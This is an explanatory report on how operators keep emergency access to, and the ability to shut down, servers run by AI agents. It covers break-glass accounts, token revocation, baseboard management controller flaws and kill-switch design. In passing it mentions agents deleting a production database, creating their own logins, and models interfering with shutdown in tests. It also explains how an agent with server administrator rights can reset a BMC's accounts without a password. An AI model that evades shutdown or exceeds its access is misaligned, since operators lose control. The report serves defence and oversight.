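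Microsoft advises organizations that use Entra, its login service, to have at least two emergency accounts, each with the highest administrator role permanently active. The accounts should exist only in Microsoft's cloud, so that they still work when the organization's own identity provider is down, and should not depend on any employee's phone.

Many organizations block some logins, such as those from devices the company doesn't manage. Microsoft advises exempting emergency accounts from any rule that could block them during an emergency. The accounts still need strong authentication, such as a physical security key, but the method should differ from the one administrators normally use. That way, if administrators usually approve logins on their phones, they can still use the emergency accounts when the phone network fails.

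The security keys should be kept in fireproof safes in separate places, where several authorized people can reach them. Every login should alert the other administrators, who then review whether it was a drill, an emergency or misuse. Microsoft also recommends testing the accounts at least every 90 days and whenever the IT staff changes. If a hidden fault arises once every five years, an account tested on that schedule would be unusable about 2.5% of the time.

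Emergency accounts must also be exempt from any cleanup of unused accounts, whether a scheduled program or an agent does it. Entra blocks deletion of the last account with the highest role, but this doesn't help if that account belongs to the agent.

An account that is always on, can do everything and is exempt from the usual rules is also worth stealing, and intruders do use stolen management passwords. AWS (2022) recommends a narrower design, in which the emergency login comes from an account used for nothing else and can only take on a role designed for recovery. This limits what a thief can do, but the role may lack a permission that operators unexpectedly need.

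### When the emergency login needs the broken one

Suppose the small firm's owner keeps the server's emergency password in an online password manager that requires the company login. If the agent deletes the owner's company account, the emergency account still works, but the owner can't read its password. A paper copy in a safe would avoid this circular dependency, in which the way to repair a system depends on the system itself.

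Microsoft describes a circular lockout that doesn't involve a stored password. An organization can keep its administrator roles dormant until a colleague approves their use. If it names no approvers, administrators whose roles are already active become the approvers. If every administrator role is dormant, nobody can approve a request and the organization is locked out, even though each setting looked cautious.

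One of AWS's emergency routes has a similar weakness. When IAM Identity Center, AWS's central login service for staff, is down, users can sign in to AWS directly through their organization's identity provider. AWS notes that this works only while that provider is available, and recommends break-glass access for customers who don't want to depend on it. In AWS's *Emergency failover process*, the provider's administrator switches the route on, then users request access by email, Slack or another existing method. If the provider also failed, staff who log in to email and Slack through it could not send the request.

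AWS's *SEC03-BP03 Establish emergency access process* advises customers to list the systems that each emergency procedure assumes are still working. Operators running an agent should also check whether the agent can change any of those systems.

Operators can also remove the circular dependencies. When Atlassian, which makes workplace software, planned how to recover its entire platform, it preferred redesigning its systems to relying on emergency-only fixes. Everyday use then tests the recovery route. But the redesign takes a lot of engineering, so a small firm will usually do better with a safe.

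### Cloudflare's login page

Cloudflare carries and protects traffic for many websites. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) traces the outage to a routine change to database permissions at 11:05 UTC. The change made a query return duplicate rows, which doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare uses to tell bots from people. The file then had more entries than the traffic software could accept, and the software crashed across the network. Engineers restored most traffic at 14:30 by sending out an older version of the file, and all services were working by 17:06.

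Cloudflare's dashboard, where customers change their settings, mostly kept running, but most users could not log in. The login page used Turnstile, Cloudflare's test for whether a visitor is human, and Turnstile had failed with the network. Customers who were already signed in, or whose programs had an access token, could still make changes. The login problems lasted from 11:30 to 13:10 and returned from 14:40 to 15:30, after the main repair, because a backlog of login attempts overwhelmed the dashboard.

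In *Code Orange* (2025), a recovery plan written after this outage and a shorter one on December 5, Cloudflare admitted that its security systems had also kept its own staff from the tools they needed. Circular dependencies had taken down some internal systems. Cloudflare protects its internal tools with its own products, so a network-wide failure can block staff from the tools they need to repair it.

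In May 2026, Cloudflare said that its emergency routes had been open to only a handful of people and had given them few tools. It has now built backup ways to authorize staff for 18 key services, and more than 200 employees took part in a drill on April 7, 2026. The drill is good evidence that staff know the procedure, but Cloudflare has not said whether participants were cut off from the ordinary network.

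Prince reports that existing sessions also kept working at Access, a product that other companies use to control their staff's logins, even though new logins failed for most users. This helps an operator who is already logged in, but an agent's session can survive in the same way after an operator has disabled its account.

### Why revocation takes time

When an agent logs in, the login service usually gives it a token, a piece of data with an expiry time and a digital signature. The agent presents the token with each request. In a common design, the service receiving the request checks the signature and expiry time itself, without contacting the login service. IDPro, an association of identity specialists, explains that tokens spare systems from revalidating every request. But without contacting the login service, the receiving service can't detect that someone has revoked the token.

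Suppose the firm's agent receives a 60-minute token at 14:00 and the owner revokes it at 14:05. The login service will issue no more tokens, but other services will accept the existing one for another 55 minutes. At one command every ten seconds, the agent could send 330 more commands in that time, and the agent at PocketOS deleted the live database with one.

If operators revoke access at a random moment, the agent's token has half its lifetime left on average. Shorter lifetimes reduce the delay before the agent loses access, but the agent has to renew its token more often.

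| Token lifetime | Longest delay after revocation | Average delay | Commands in the average delay, at one every ten seconds | Renewals a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 24 hours | 12 hours | 4,320 | 1 |
| 60 minutes | 60 minutes | 30 minutes | 180 | 24 |
| 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 45 | 96 |
| 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 15 | 288 |
| 1 minute | 1 minute | 30 seconds | 3 | 1,440 |

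These delays apply only if the agent can't renew its access. Many programs also hold a refresh token, a longer-lived credential for fetching new access tokens. If the owner revokes only the access token, the agent can get another with the refresh token.

Services can avoid the delay by checking for revocation on each request. NHI Management Group, which publishes advice on logins for software, suggests a list of revoked tokens, a live query to the login service, or a rule at a gateway that all requests pass through. With a live query, the firm's token would stop working at 14:05. But every request then has to wait for the login service to answer. If that service goes down, the other services must either refuse everyone, including the operators, or risk accepting revoked tokens.

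Services often save time by remembering recent answers to permission checks, which brings back some of the delay in withdrawing access, as in OpenAI's Control Room. Some systems check permissions only once, when they start. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with CISA, the NSA and the cybersecurity agencies of Canada, New Zealand and the UK, gives the example of a customer-support agent. After an intruder takes over one of its components, the agent keeps using old approvals to reach sensitive account functions.

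A blunter method is to replace the key that the login service uses to sign its tokens. Once services stop trusting the old key, they reject every token signed with it, including the operators' own. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), a draft from NIST, the US standards institute, advises US agencies and cloud providers on these problems. *NIST IR 8587 (Initial Public Draft) analysis* (Łaskawiec, 2026) compares the draft with the login software Keycloak and reports that the draft suggests both automatic replacement of signing keys and a way to revoke individual tokens. IDPro considers real-time revocation among the most secure practices, but suggests that organizations that aren't ready for it consider short-lived tokens with narrow permissions.

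### What disabling the agent's account leaves behind

Many keys for programs never expire. Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo warn in *Back to the Future*, a NIST blog post on logins for agents, that anyone with a copy of such a key can use it, and that people often leave keys unprotected in settings files, notes and logs. The firm's agent can read every file on the server, so it may have keys that the owner never meant to give it. Disabling the agent's account does not disable keys that belong to other programs.

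The owner would have to replace every key the agent could have read. Each replacement breaks the program that uses the old key until someone installs the new key. If the firm has 20 such keys and replacing each one takes ten minutes, the job takes more than three hours.

The agent may also have created its own logins, as OpenAI's agents had before responders revoked their credentials in July 2026. It may have started other agents, each with a separate token. The owner should first remove the agent's right to create accounts and keys, because otherwise it can make new ones faster than a person can delete them. The owner can then find unfamiliar accounts by comparing the current ones with an older list that the agent couldn't edit.

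Revoking the agent's access stops new requests, but not necessarily work that a service has already accepted. A remote-login session can stay open after the owner deletes the key that opened it. A cleanup job that the agent scheduled for 3 a.m. may run under the server's own account, which nobody has disabled. The owner also has to close open sessions and search the queues for pending work.

If the agent runs only on the firm's server, the owner can remove much of the need to revoke tokens quickly by first forcing the server off through its baseboard management controller (BMC). No process on the server can then use the tokens before they expire. Slow revocation matters much more if the agent runs on someone else's machines or has put keys where another program can use them.

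### Remedies and their costs

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad or unrestricted access. The firm's use of its agent already goes against this advice. The agencies' remedies could reduce the firm's risk, but the agencies give no measurements of how well the remedies work and say that standards and security tools for agents are still immature.

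The agencies advise giving each agent its own identity, with its own keys. NIST finds that people commonly lend agents their personal or company logins instead. An owner who has done this can't disable the agent's login without disabling their own, and no one can tell from the logs which of them made a change. The agencies also advise organizations to keep a registry of approved agents, compare it regularly with the agents running, and deny access to any agent or key not listed.

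If every service checked logins against a central registry that the agent could not edit, a login the agent had created would not work. Someone has to maintain the registry, though, and many of the services a small firm uses probably can't check one. NIST notes that a central record is harder to keep when agents run on people's own computers. The firm can at least create a separate account for the agent on each system and keep a list of those accounts on paper.

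The Australian Signals Directorate recommends credentials that expire when the job is complete, and new ones for each high-impact action. An agent whose tokens last five minutes loses access if the login service is down for longer than that, possibly halfway through a task. Operators may want longer sessions for themselves to stay signed in during an outage like Cloudflare's, but a thief could then use a stolen session for longer.

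Services can also require proof that whoever presents a token holds a matching secret key. NIST recommends this to protect against token theft, because a copied token is useless without the key. This protects less against an agent that administers the machine that stores the key, since the agent may be able to copy both the key and the token.

A gateway could give the firm a single place to cut off the agent. The owner would move the program that runs the agent to a separate machine and put the gateway between that machine and everything the agent administers. The gateway would hold the logins itself, as the tool servers for Juniper routers do. Closing it at 14:05 would block all further requests through it, even if the agent's token had not yet expired. The Australian Signals Directorate similarly recommends a central check of identity and permission on every request.

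If the gateway breaks, the agent can't work. The gateway is also an attractive target for intruders, and someone other than the agent has to keep it updated. It controls only the requests that pass through it. An agent with full administrator rights on the server could install a program there that keeps running after the gateway closes, so the gateway needs to restrict commands as well as relay them.

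Finally, the agencies would prohibit agents from changing their own privileges. The firm should extend this rule to the owner's login, the emergency accounts and the BMC's accounts. This is awkward on a single server, because the agent's administrator rights cover every account. The owner would have to limit the agent to certain administrative commands and create staff accounts by hand, which is little work for a dozen people. A company with thousands of employees might let an agent manage ordinary accounts but not administrators' accounts.

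The owner could instead approve each sensitive change, and the Australian Signals Directorate wants human approval for actions where mistakes would have serious consequences. But NIST warns that people who receive too many requests start clicking "allow" by reflex. Approvals are more useful if they are rare, and an agent with no rights over the owner's account generates no requests to change it, because it can't make those changes.

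Standards for withdrawing an agent's access everywhere at once are at an early stage. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask the public how organizations should issue, update and revoke agents' keys. They list SCIM, an existing standard for creating and removing accounts across many systems, as one candidate. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a talk on NIST's next steps in November 2026. Unless the firm's services already share a login system or support such a standard, the owner has to remove the agent from each one separately.

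## How did management controllers become a target?

A baseboard management controller (BMC) can force a server's power off, open its console and reinstall its operating system, so anyone who takes over the BMC can do the same. Researchers have warned about this since 2013, and criminals were breaking in through BMCs by 2018. In June 2025 the US government added a BMC flaw to its list of flaws that attackers already use. The biggest concern for operators of AI agents is that no outside intruder is needed, because on many servers, software with administrator rights can change the BMC's accounts without a BMC password.

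### The 2013 warnings

Security researcher Dan Farmer started the public argument in January 2013 with a paper on IPMI, the standard set of commands for managing servers remotely. Farmer (2013) explained in *IPMI* that the BMC can take full control of the server's memory, while the server is "both blind and impotent" against the BMC. He also found two serious flaws in IPMI itself.

One flaw is in the login procedure of IPMI 2.0. Before users have proved who they are, the BMC sends them a value computed from the account's password. An attacker can test guesses against that value on another computer without triggering a lockout or alarm. The other flaw is an option that lets people in with any password. Rapid7 (2013), a security company, reported this option on BMCs from HP, Dell and Supermicro and thought it probably affected every version of IPMI 2.0. Rapid7's chief research officer, HD Moore,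 scanned the internet and found more than 100,000 servers and workstations with at least one of six flaws, according to Dark Reading's *Researcher HD Moore so far has discovered around 300,000 servers online*.

In *Illuminating the Security Issues with Lights-Out Server Management* (2013), Anthony Bonkoski and Alex Halderman of the University of Michigan analyzed a Supermicro server's BMC software, written by a supplier called ATEN. The software checked users' permissions in their own browsers instead of on the BMC, and memory errors in its login page could give a stranger full control. CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, published a notice describing the same kinds of error. Of the 64 software images that Supermicro offered for download, 30 appeared vulnerable, covering 135 models. The researchers also ran a scan and found more than 100,000 BMCs of several brands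 on public addresses. They had some anecdotes about BMCs sending spam, but could not otherwise tell whether attackers were using any of them.

The US government issued its first alert that July, CISA's *Risks of Using the Intelligent Platform Management Interface (IPMI)* (2013). It advised owners to disable anonymous logins and the option that skips the password check. It also advised them to erase the passwords stored in a server's BMC when retiring it, or to destroy the chip or main board if the manufacturer gives no instructions for erasing them. Erasure matters because IPMI's login procedure requires the BMC to keep each password in a recoverable form.

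A year later, Farmer scanned the internet for exposed BMCs. The Register (2014) reports that the scan found more than 230,000, and that an attacker could have compromised over 90% of them using a handful of basic weaknesses. About 83% gave out password data before login, according to TechCentral.ie's *Many servers expose insecure out-of-band management interfaces to the Internet* (2014). With a home computer and a modest word list, Farmer recovered passwords for 30% of the BMCs tested. Each recovered password could open more than one server, because operators often use the same password for a whole group of BMCs.

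### From research to ransomware

In May 2017, Intel disclosed a flaw in Active Management Technology (AMT), which gives companies BMC-like control over office PCs. Researcher Maksim Malyutin had found that strangers could log in without a password. The number of PCs at risk is hard to estimate because most are on internal networks. *Lights Out* (Moore, 2026), a survey of management equipment, found only 15 devices that responded as AMT on the public internet.

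A month after Intel's disclosure, Microsoft described intruders who had used AMT without exploiting any flaw in it. They moved files over its ordinary serial connection, which bypasses the PC's firewall.

Criminals were also attacking servers' BMCs. Moore calls a 2017 flaw in HPE's iLO the most exploited bug in that product. In 2018, an HPE server displayed a ransom notice demanding two bitcoin, then worth about A$24,000. iTnews' *HPE servers targeted by ransomware criminals* reports that the attackers guessed administrators' passwords through IPMI, and that 5,040 systems exposed the same generation of iLO to the internet.

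The JungleSec ransomware followed late that year. Its operators entered servers through IPMI, in at least one case with the manufacturer's default password, and encrypted the files. It is unclear how many servers they hit. *Did the world listen?*, an investigation of about 31,000 exposed Supermicro systems, found that attackers had used default passwords or known IPMI flaws to break into most of the compromised BMCs.

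In 2019, the security company Eclypsium showed that a change to a BMC could outlast a customer's lease. Some cloud providers rent out whole physical servers and give the customer administrator rights. In a test called Cloudborne, researchers rented a server from IBM's cloud, made a harmless change to its BMC software and returned it. When they rented the same server again, the change was still there. The test showed that someone could take over a server's emergency channel before its next operator logged in. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* describes how a malicious change could affect later customers. IBM responded by reinstalling the BMC software before handing a server to the next customer.

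Two years later, the Iranian security company Amnpardaz reported iLOBleed, a malicious program that attackers had installed in HPE's BMCs. According to Moore, it had been present since about 2020 and could wipe the server's disks on command. Reinstalling the operating system did not remove it. If an administrator tried to update the BMC's software, iLOBleed faked the update and stayed in place.

An infected BMC can report a false power state, just as it can report a false software version. This is a problem for an owner who relies on the BMC to confirm that an agent's server is off. A switched power strip that measures current would give the owner a reading from separate equipment.

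### The first BMC flaw on the government's list

In March 2025, Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC, BMC software that the American company AMI supplies to server makers. The BMC trusted requests that appeared to come from its own server, so a remote attacker could forge such a request and gain full administrative control without a password. The flaw, CVE-2024-54085, received the highest possible severity score.

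Eclypsium lists what an attacker could do with that control, including installing ransomware, damaging the hardware with excess voltage and restarting the server endlessly. In the last case, the attacker would be using the operators' own shutdown channel to keep their server down, and the operators could end the loop only by going to the machine. Eclypsium sells protection for this kind of equipment, so it has an interest in describing the worst case, but a BMC ordinarily has these powers.

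On June 25, 2025, CISA added the flaw to its catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities, citing evidence of active exploitation. The announcement did not identify the attackers or victims, so the scale of the attacks is unknown. In its *July 2 Advisory* (2025), Censys counted 4,110 exposed devices that seemed to run AMI's software, but it could not tell which still had the flaw.

Federal civilian agencies had until July 16 to fix the flaw, according to NVD, the US government's database of security flaws. By then it had been public for four months. The database also lists nine products from the storage company NetApp as affected, because they contain AMI's code. A NetApp customer who had never heard of AMI would have had little reason to act on the March disclosure.

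### New flaws and old ones in 2026

Thirteen years after Farmer's paper, the security company Lava counted the BMCs that still gave out password hashes before login. Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026) reports that 36,872 BMCs answered from the public internet and 24,650 of them gave out hashes. Lava judged that about a third of the captured hashes could be cracked using public word lists or predictable factory passwords. One login page carried a ransom note, though nobody has confirmed whether the attackers encrypted anything.

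Giving each machine a random factory password instead of a shared default had helped less than the designers presumably hoped. Supermicro's factory passwords have about 141 trillion possibilities, but Lava estimated that a machine with eight graphics cards could try them all in about an hour. A random 16-character password of digits and upper- and lower-case letters would take the same machine tens of billions of years. Supermicro advised customers to change the factory password during setup and said it would consider longer ones for future hardware.

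Moore presented a larger study of BMCs and other equipment that operators use in emergencies at two security conferences in August 2026. The public scan found 83,659 BMCs, 6,345 console servers, 875 power distribution units (which include switched power strips) and 707 remote keyboard-and-screen devices, which give BMC-like console access to computers without a BMC. Another 27,796 devices appeared to be decoys, which researchers set up to watch attackers.

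The study found 123 confirmed flaws, nine of them critical. Eleven were in products from Lantronix, which makes console servers, and nine in products from Eaton, which makes power equipment. So if the owner of the small firm buys a console server and a power strip to avoid relying on the BMC, those devices need updates and strong passwords too.

Most of the 123 flaws are useful only to someone who already has a login, but a few let an attacker in without one and affect widely used software. Moore estimates that these few raised the share of management devices on the internet that an attacker could easily take over without a password from 2% to 23%. In a sample of 130,448 devices on companies' internal networks, the share rose from 8% to 29%. In a second talk, Moore also counted weak passwords, and the share rose from 8% to 21% on the internet and from 12% to 30% on internal networks.

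These machines are vulnerable, and attackers may or may not have touched them. Kerner (2026) reports in *Out of band, out of mind* that the flaws were still largely unpatched in August. runZero, the company Moore co-founded, sells tools for finding such equipment. Its *Lights Out BMC Research* (2026) lists affected products from HPE, Dell, Supermicro, AMI and others, and withholds the technical details until the makers have had time to respond. Details of critical flaws in OpenBMC, a free BMC program, came out on September 15, as todb (2026) announced in *Lights Out*.

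AI did much of the searching. Between July 1 and August 2, the project used 38 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. In one test, eight models examined the same part of an HPE controller for twelve tracked weaknesses. All eight found the same six, and two others were each found by only one model. Most leads proved false, so the project still needed a lot of checking by people and test equipment.

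An agent trying to defeat its operator's BMC could run a similar search. The agent would probably need skill, time and access to the hardware, but operators can no longer assume that a BMC is too obscure for anyone to examine.

### Why BMCs stay vulnerable

According to eWeek's *Embedded Device Flaws Underscore Infrastructure Vulnerability*, Farmer traced the problems to the protocol, the manufacturers' software and the way owners set it up. Owners can directly correct only the setup.

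Manufacturers often use BMC software written by other companies. Farmer's page *In Which I Savagely Impugn the Honor and Monoculture of IPMI* explains that three or more companies often contribute to a BMC, including a chip maker, a firmware supplier and the brand on the case. A few suppliers serve many brands, so a mistake in their code spreads widely. Binarly (2023), a security company, described the same supply-chain problem after finding flaws in Supermicro's BMC software that could let a remote attacker control the server.

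The chain also delays repairs. After the supplier fixes its code, each brand has to build and test an update, and each owner has to install it. Schneier on Security's *The Eavesdropping System in Your Computer* (2013) quotes Farmer's complaint that owners can't write a fix themselves, because BMCs accept only software that the manufacturer has signed. That restriction also makes malicious software harder to install.

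Anyone can inspect and improve OpenBMC's code, but a serious flaw in it could affect more brands at once than a flaw in one manufacturer's own program. Moore notes that Supermicro, Dell, Nvidia and large cloud companies use OpenBMC, and expects it to become the common choice.

No update can remove the password leak from IPMI 2.0, because the specification requires it. Owners have to turn IPMI off, block outsiders' access to it or choose a password too hard to guess. Many have moved to Redfish, the newer standard, but Farmer noted in 2021 that manufacturers had added Redfish without removing IPMI. Redfish also has flaws, including the one in AMI's software.

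Even a fully updated BMC may still have its factory password. Moore found 694 HPE servers in use at 84 organizations that still had the password printed on their factory label. Of these, 269 were running the last update HPE released for their generation. Nearly all the servers were an older model, but this is poor evidence that owners of newer ones change the password more often, because many newer servers have a more complex factory password and Moore had not searched through all the possibilities.

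A BMC stays on after its server shuts down, so it still accepts network connections when a firm switches off the server for the holidays. Security software on the server usually can't detect activity on the BMC. Guessing a password from leaked data causes no failed logins, so it doesn't trigger an alarm that counts them.

Some BMCs also end up on the wrong network. Kerner explains that if a BMC shares a port with its server, a reset can make it request a new address from whatever network the port is connected to. If that network is exposed to the internet, the BMC is too. An agent reorganizing a firm's network cables or switch settings could cause the same exposure without logging in to the BMC.

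### When the agent already runs on the server

A dedicated network port protects the BMC from the ordinary network, but programs on its own server can still reach it through an internal connection meant for maintenance. On many servers, this connection requires no login, so any program with administrator rights on the server can act as a BMC administrator.

According to Moore, such a program can create a BMC account, change a password or replace the BMC's software. HPE built a similar automatic login into at least one generation of its controllers. In 2019, researchers disclosed an even more basic fault in some BMC chips. It let software on the server read and rewrite the BMC's memory directly, and manufacturers kept selling affected parts for years.

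This weakens the emergency equipment described for the small firm. The owner had put the BMC on a dedicated port and kept its password from the agent. But the agent has administrator rights on the server, so on many models it doesn't need the password. If it resets the BMC's accounts while tidying up, the owner can still reach the BMC over the cellular link but can't log in.

The danger is greater if an intruder has taken over the agent, because the BMC may give the intruder access to other equipment. The management network was supposed to be separate from everything the agent administers, but the BMC is attached to both. Farmer warned in 2013 that an intruder on a server gains access to the private management network. The firm's console server, power strip and emergency route to the office router are also on that network.

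Many BMCs let operators restrict or close the internal connection. Moore reports that companies renting out physical servers do this because their customers have administrator rights, but the companies still need to control the hardware. These companies face much the same problem as an agent's operator. OpenBMC has a filter that limits commands from the server, but operators have to turn it on. Maintenance programs on the server may then stop working, so the firm's owner would have to update the BMC by hand.

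The owner should test the setting by trying to reconfigure the BMC and switch the connection back on from an administrator account on the server. Both attempts should fail. If the hardware offers no such protection, the owner can't treat the BMC as out-of-band for this agent.

The switched power strip is then the better last resort. The server has no internal connection to it, and cutting the mains stops both the server and a compromised BMC. The strip needs protection from the BMC, because both use the management network. Moore recommends giving each device its own VLAN, a section of the network that software keeps separate from the rest. In the firm, a management switch that the agent can't administer could let the owner's connection reach every device while blocking the devices from contacting one another.

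If an intruder has had administrator rights on a server, turning it off and reinstalling the operating system may not remove the intruder's access. The BMC's software and accounts are stored on a separate chip, which reinstalling the system or replacing the disk does not change. The owner may have to ask the manufacturer to restore the BMC, or replace the main board to be sure.

### An attack on a dedicated shutdown system

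An emergency system can be a target even if all it does is shut things down. In 2017, intruders attacked the safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. These controllers, which Schneider Electric sells as Triconex, monitor conditions such as pressure and stop the process if it becomes dangerous. They are separate from the controllers that run the plant day to day.

FireEye, the security company that investigated, called the malware Triton. The intruders had reached a computer that engineers used to program the safety controllers, and used it to try to change the controllers' instructions. If they had succeeded, they could have prevented an emergency shutdown or caused one for no reason. FireEye believed the intruders were developing the ability to cause physical damage.

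The attack failed visibly because each controller has redundant processors that compare their programs. When the programs did not match, the controllers moved to their safe state, the condition they are meant to enter when something goes wrong, and the plant shut down. The shutdown alerted staff and led to the investigation. The safe state worked as intended, but the shutdown would also have satisfied an attacker who only wanted to stop production.

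Triconex controllers also have a physical key that determines whether anyone can reprogram them. At the plant, staff had left it in the position that allows programming. A network intruder can't turn the key, but engineers who often change the program have a reason to leave it in that position. An operator who opens a BMC's internal connection for an update can likewise forget to close it afterwards.

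The Triton attack shows that keeping a shutdown system's purpose separate from ordinary operations is not enough if a computer on the network can rewrite the system's instructions. It does not show that such attacks are common. The intruders had considerable resources, and US prosecutors later charged an employee of a Russian defense ministry research institute over the attack.

### Has the official advice worked?

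In June 2023, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published joint advice on protecting BMCs. They recommended changing default passwords, keeping BMCs on an isolated part of the network, installing updates and watching for unexpected changes to the software. They also warned organizations not to ignore BMCs they had never deliberately used. An unused BMC is still running, and nobody is likely to notice if someone else logs in.

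CISA went further with federal civilian agencies. A directive issued the same month required them to take any management interface off the internet, or put it behind a separate access control, within 14 days of discovering it or hearing about it from CISA. The directive covered routers, firewalls and other equipment as well as BMCs. Private companies did not have to follow it.

Moore gives more specific advice about flaws that passwords don't address. Moore recommends first turning off IPMI where possible, then closing the internal connection from the server. The next step is to give every BMC a unique username and password, since an unpredictable username also makes the password leak harder to exploit. Moore also recommends using a dedicated port and limiting which addresses can reach Redfish. A small firm could make most of these changes in an afternoon if its BMC supports them.

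Far fewer BMCs answer IPMI requests over the internet than in 2013. The scans used different methods, so the counts in the table are only roughly comparable.

| Date | Source | Devices on the public internet | What the scan counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | *Internet of Threats* | About 300,000 | Devices answering IPMI |
| June 2014 | *Internet of Threats* | About 250,000 | Devices answering IPMI |
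| 2014 | The Register, on Farmer's scan | More than 230,000 | BMCs answering IPMI |
| January 2015 | *Internet of Threats* | About 210,000 | Devices answering IPMI |
| 2026 | Help Net Security, on Lava's count | 36,872 | BMCs answering IPMI |
| 2026 | Kerner, on Moore's scan | About 51,000 | Devices answering IPMI |
| 2026 | Moore | 83,659 | BMCs reachable in any way |

The first three counts in one series come from *Internet of Threats* (2015), a presentation on exposed devices. Even the higher IPMI count for 2026 is about a sixth of the 2013 figure, a drop too large to be explained by scanning methods alone. The number of BMCs giving out password data has also fallen. If Farmer's 83% applied to all 230,000 BMCs in the 2014 survey, about 190,000 gave out password data then, compared with roughly 24,000 in 2026.

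This evidence gives little reason to credit the 2023 directive with the decline. Exposure was already falling by 2014, federal agencies own only a small share of the world's servers, and none of these counts shows what happened just before and after the directive. Owners have also replaced old servers, and internet providers may block more of this traffic. Some exposure has moved from IPMI to Redfish, which Moore's scan found on about twice as many devices as IPMI.

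BTW Media (2026) points out that the flaw Lava measured is old and that protections against it have long been known. SANS, a security training organization, reports that its testers still find IPMI weaknesses "ALL the time". The owners who remain exposed may be the hardest to reach with advice. Moore also sees survivor bias in the internet figures, since the machines still online may be those that have withstood years of attacks.

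Management devices are less secure on internal networks, where 47% of those in Moore's sample gave out password data, compared with 19% on the internet. The sample comes from runZero's customers, who may not be typical, though they do pay someone to look for such problems. Owners often leave an internal BMC poorly protected because they assume that no attacker can reach it, but an agent that administers the firm's servers is already inside the network.

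## How much power should the channel have?

If a channel can repair anything, an intruder with an operator's login can use it to take over anything, because servers identify operators only by their login. Operators can reduce this risk by choosing a less powerful channel, but it will be able to fix fewer problems.

### From a full console to a person in the room

The full remote console of a baseboard management controller (BMC) is the most powerful channel most operators have. The owner of the small firm whose AI agent runs its only server and router can use it to read error messages, delete a bad firewall rule or reinstall everything. An intruder with the same access could copy the customer records, wipe the disks or install their own software.

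A channel that can only restart the server will clear a freeze, but it won't remove a saved firewall rule, and the agent may start again when the server does. An intruder who gained access to the channel could interrupt the firm's work as often as they liked but couldn't read any files.

A channel that can only cut the power can't repair anything, but it stops every process on the server without relying on the operating system. An intruder could use it to keep the firm shut until somebody went to the office.

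A person on site can do everything the console can and also replace broken parts. Nobody can steal that ability over a network, but the person has to get there. Optus staff began restarting equipment by hand more than six hours into the 2023 outage.

| Channel | What the operator can recover | What a remote intruder would gain | Time to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full remote console | Almost anything except broken hardware | Control of the server and its data | Minutes to log in, sometimes hours to find and repair the fault |
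| Restart only | A frozen server whose saved settings are sound | Repeated interruptions and some lost data | Seconds to order, minutes for the server to start |
| Power cut only | Nothing, though it stops the agent | An outage that lasts until someone restores the power | Seconds |
| Person on site | Anything, including broken hardware | Nothing | Minutes if someone is in the building, otherwise hours |

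The firm's switched power strip has to sit between the server and any backup battery. Otherwise, the server could keep running on the battery after the strip cuts power. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) points to two recent events in which data centers lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power.

Operators can also limit a powerful channel with permissions. HPE's controllers, for example, let an administrator create an account that can switch the power but can't open the console or manage other accounts. Cloud customers can let a colleague stop a machine without letting them log in to it. Someone who steals the password to such an account can use it only to control the machine's power.

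Permissions don't help if the flaw is in the controller's own software. The AMI flaw that attackers were using in 2025 gave strangers full control without a password. An intruder who breaks into a power strip can't use it to open a console on the server, but might use it to attack other equipment on the management network.

An account that can only read logs and sensors is often more useful than it seems. Rogers's engineers took about 14 hours to find the cause of their 2022 outage, largely because they had no error logs from the failed routers. Read-only access would have given them those logs. Someone who stole the account could learn a good deal about the network but couldn't change anything.

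### When the agent can reach the channel

For most of their history, emergency consoles faced two fairly separate risks. A failed update or a mistyped route could leave operators needing the console, and an intruder could break into it. An AI agent connects these risks because an agent that administers a server may also be able to reach that server's BMC. The same mistake that makes the owner need the BMC can then disable it. In some tests, models have interfered with attempts to shut them down.

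A more powerful BMC is more useful in an emergency, but the owner also loses more when the agent breaks it. If the owner relies on the firm's BMC for the console, the power button and reinstallation, and the agent resets the BMC's accounts, the owner loses all three at once. The owner could keep all three by spreading them over equipment that the agent can't reach, but that equipment costs money and somebody has to maintain it.

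Operators may also want to give the agent an emergency channel of its own. At a company with hundreds of servers, for example, an agent could restart frozen machines overnight so that staff don't have to. It would need only a restart-only login, which should not work on the machine that runs the agent or on the equipment operators would use to stop it. If the agent misjudged which servers had frozen, it would restart some of them needlessly, which would do much less harm than reinstalling them.

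### Is the channel worth having?

A short calculation helps with this decision. All the numbers in it are invented, and they suit a company rather larger than the firm.

Suppose the company has a 5% chance each year of an emergency in which a full remote console would save it $2 million in downtime and lost data. The expected benefit is 0.05 × $2 million, or $100,000 a year. Suppose there is also a 0.5% chance each year that someone abuses the console and does $10 million of damage. The expected loss is 0.005 × $10 million, or $50,000 a year. The expected net benefit is therefore $50,000 a year, before subtracting the price of the equipment.

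That result assumes the console works whenever the company needs it. If it works in only 40% of those emergencies, perhaps because the agent that caused the emergency has often disabled it as well, the benefit falls to $40,000. The expected loss from abuse is still $50,000, so the company would be better off without the console. In general:

Net benefit = (chance of need × saving × share of emergencies in which it works) − (chance of abuse × damage)

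With these numbers, the company breaks even when the console works half the time. A company that has never tested its console with the ordinary network down can't know whether the console works more or less often than that.

A weaker channel can be the better choice. Suppose a channel can only cut the power, so it limits damage but can't repair it, and saves only $600,000 in an emergency. It works in 90% of emergencies because the agent can't reach it. Its expected benefit is 0.05 × $600,000 × 0.9, or $27,000. If the chance of abuse is the same but an intruder could do only $1 million of damage, the expected loss from abuse is $5,000.

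The company could also keep the full console disconnected until someone needs it. If it is connected for 5% of the year, for emergencies, tests and updates, and the chance of abuse falls proportionally to 0.025%, the expected loss drops to $2,500. If the delay from connecting the cable reduces the saving to $1.7 million, the benefit is $85,000.

| Arrangement (invented numbers) | Expected benefit a year | Expected loss from abuse a year | Net |
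|---|---|---|---|
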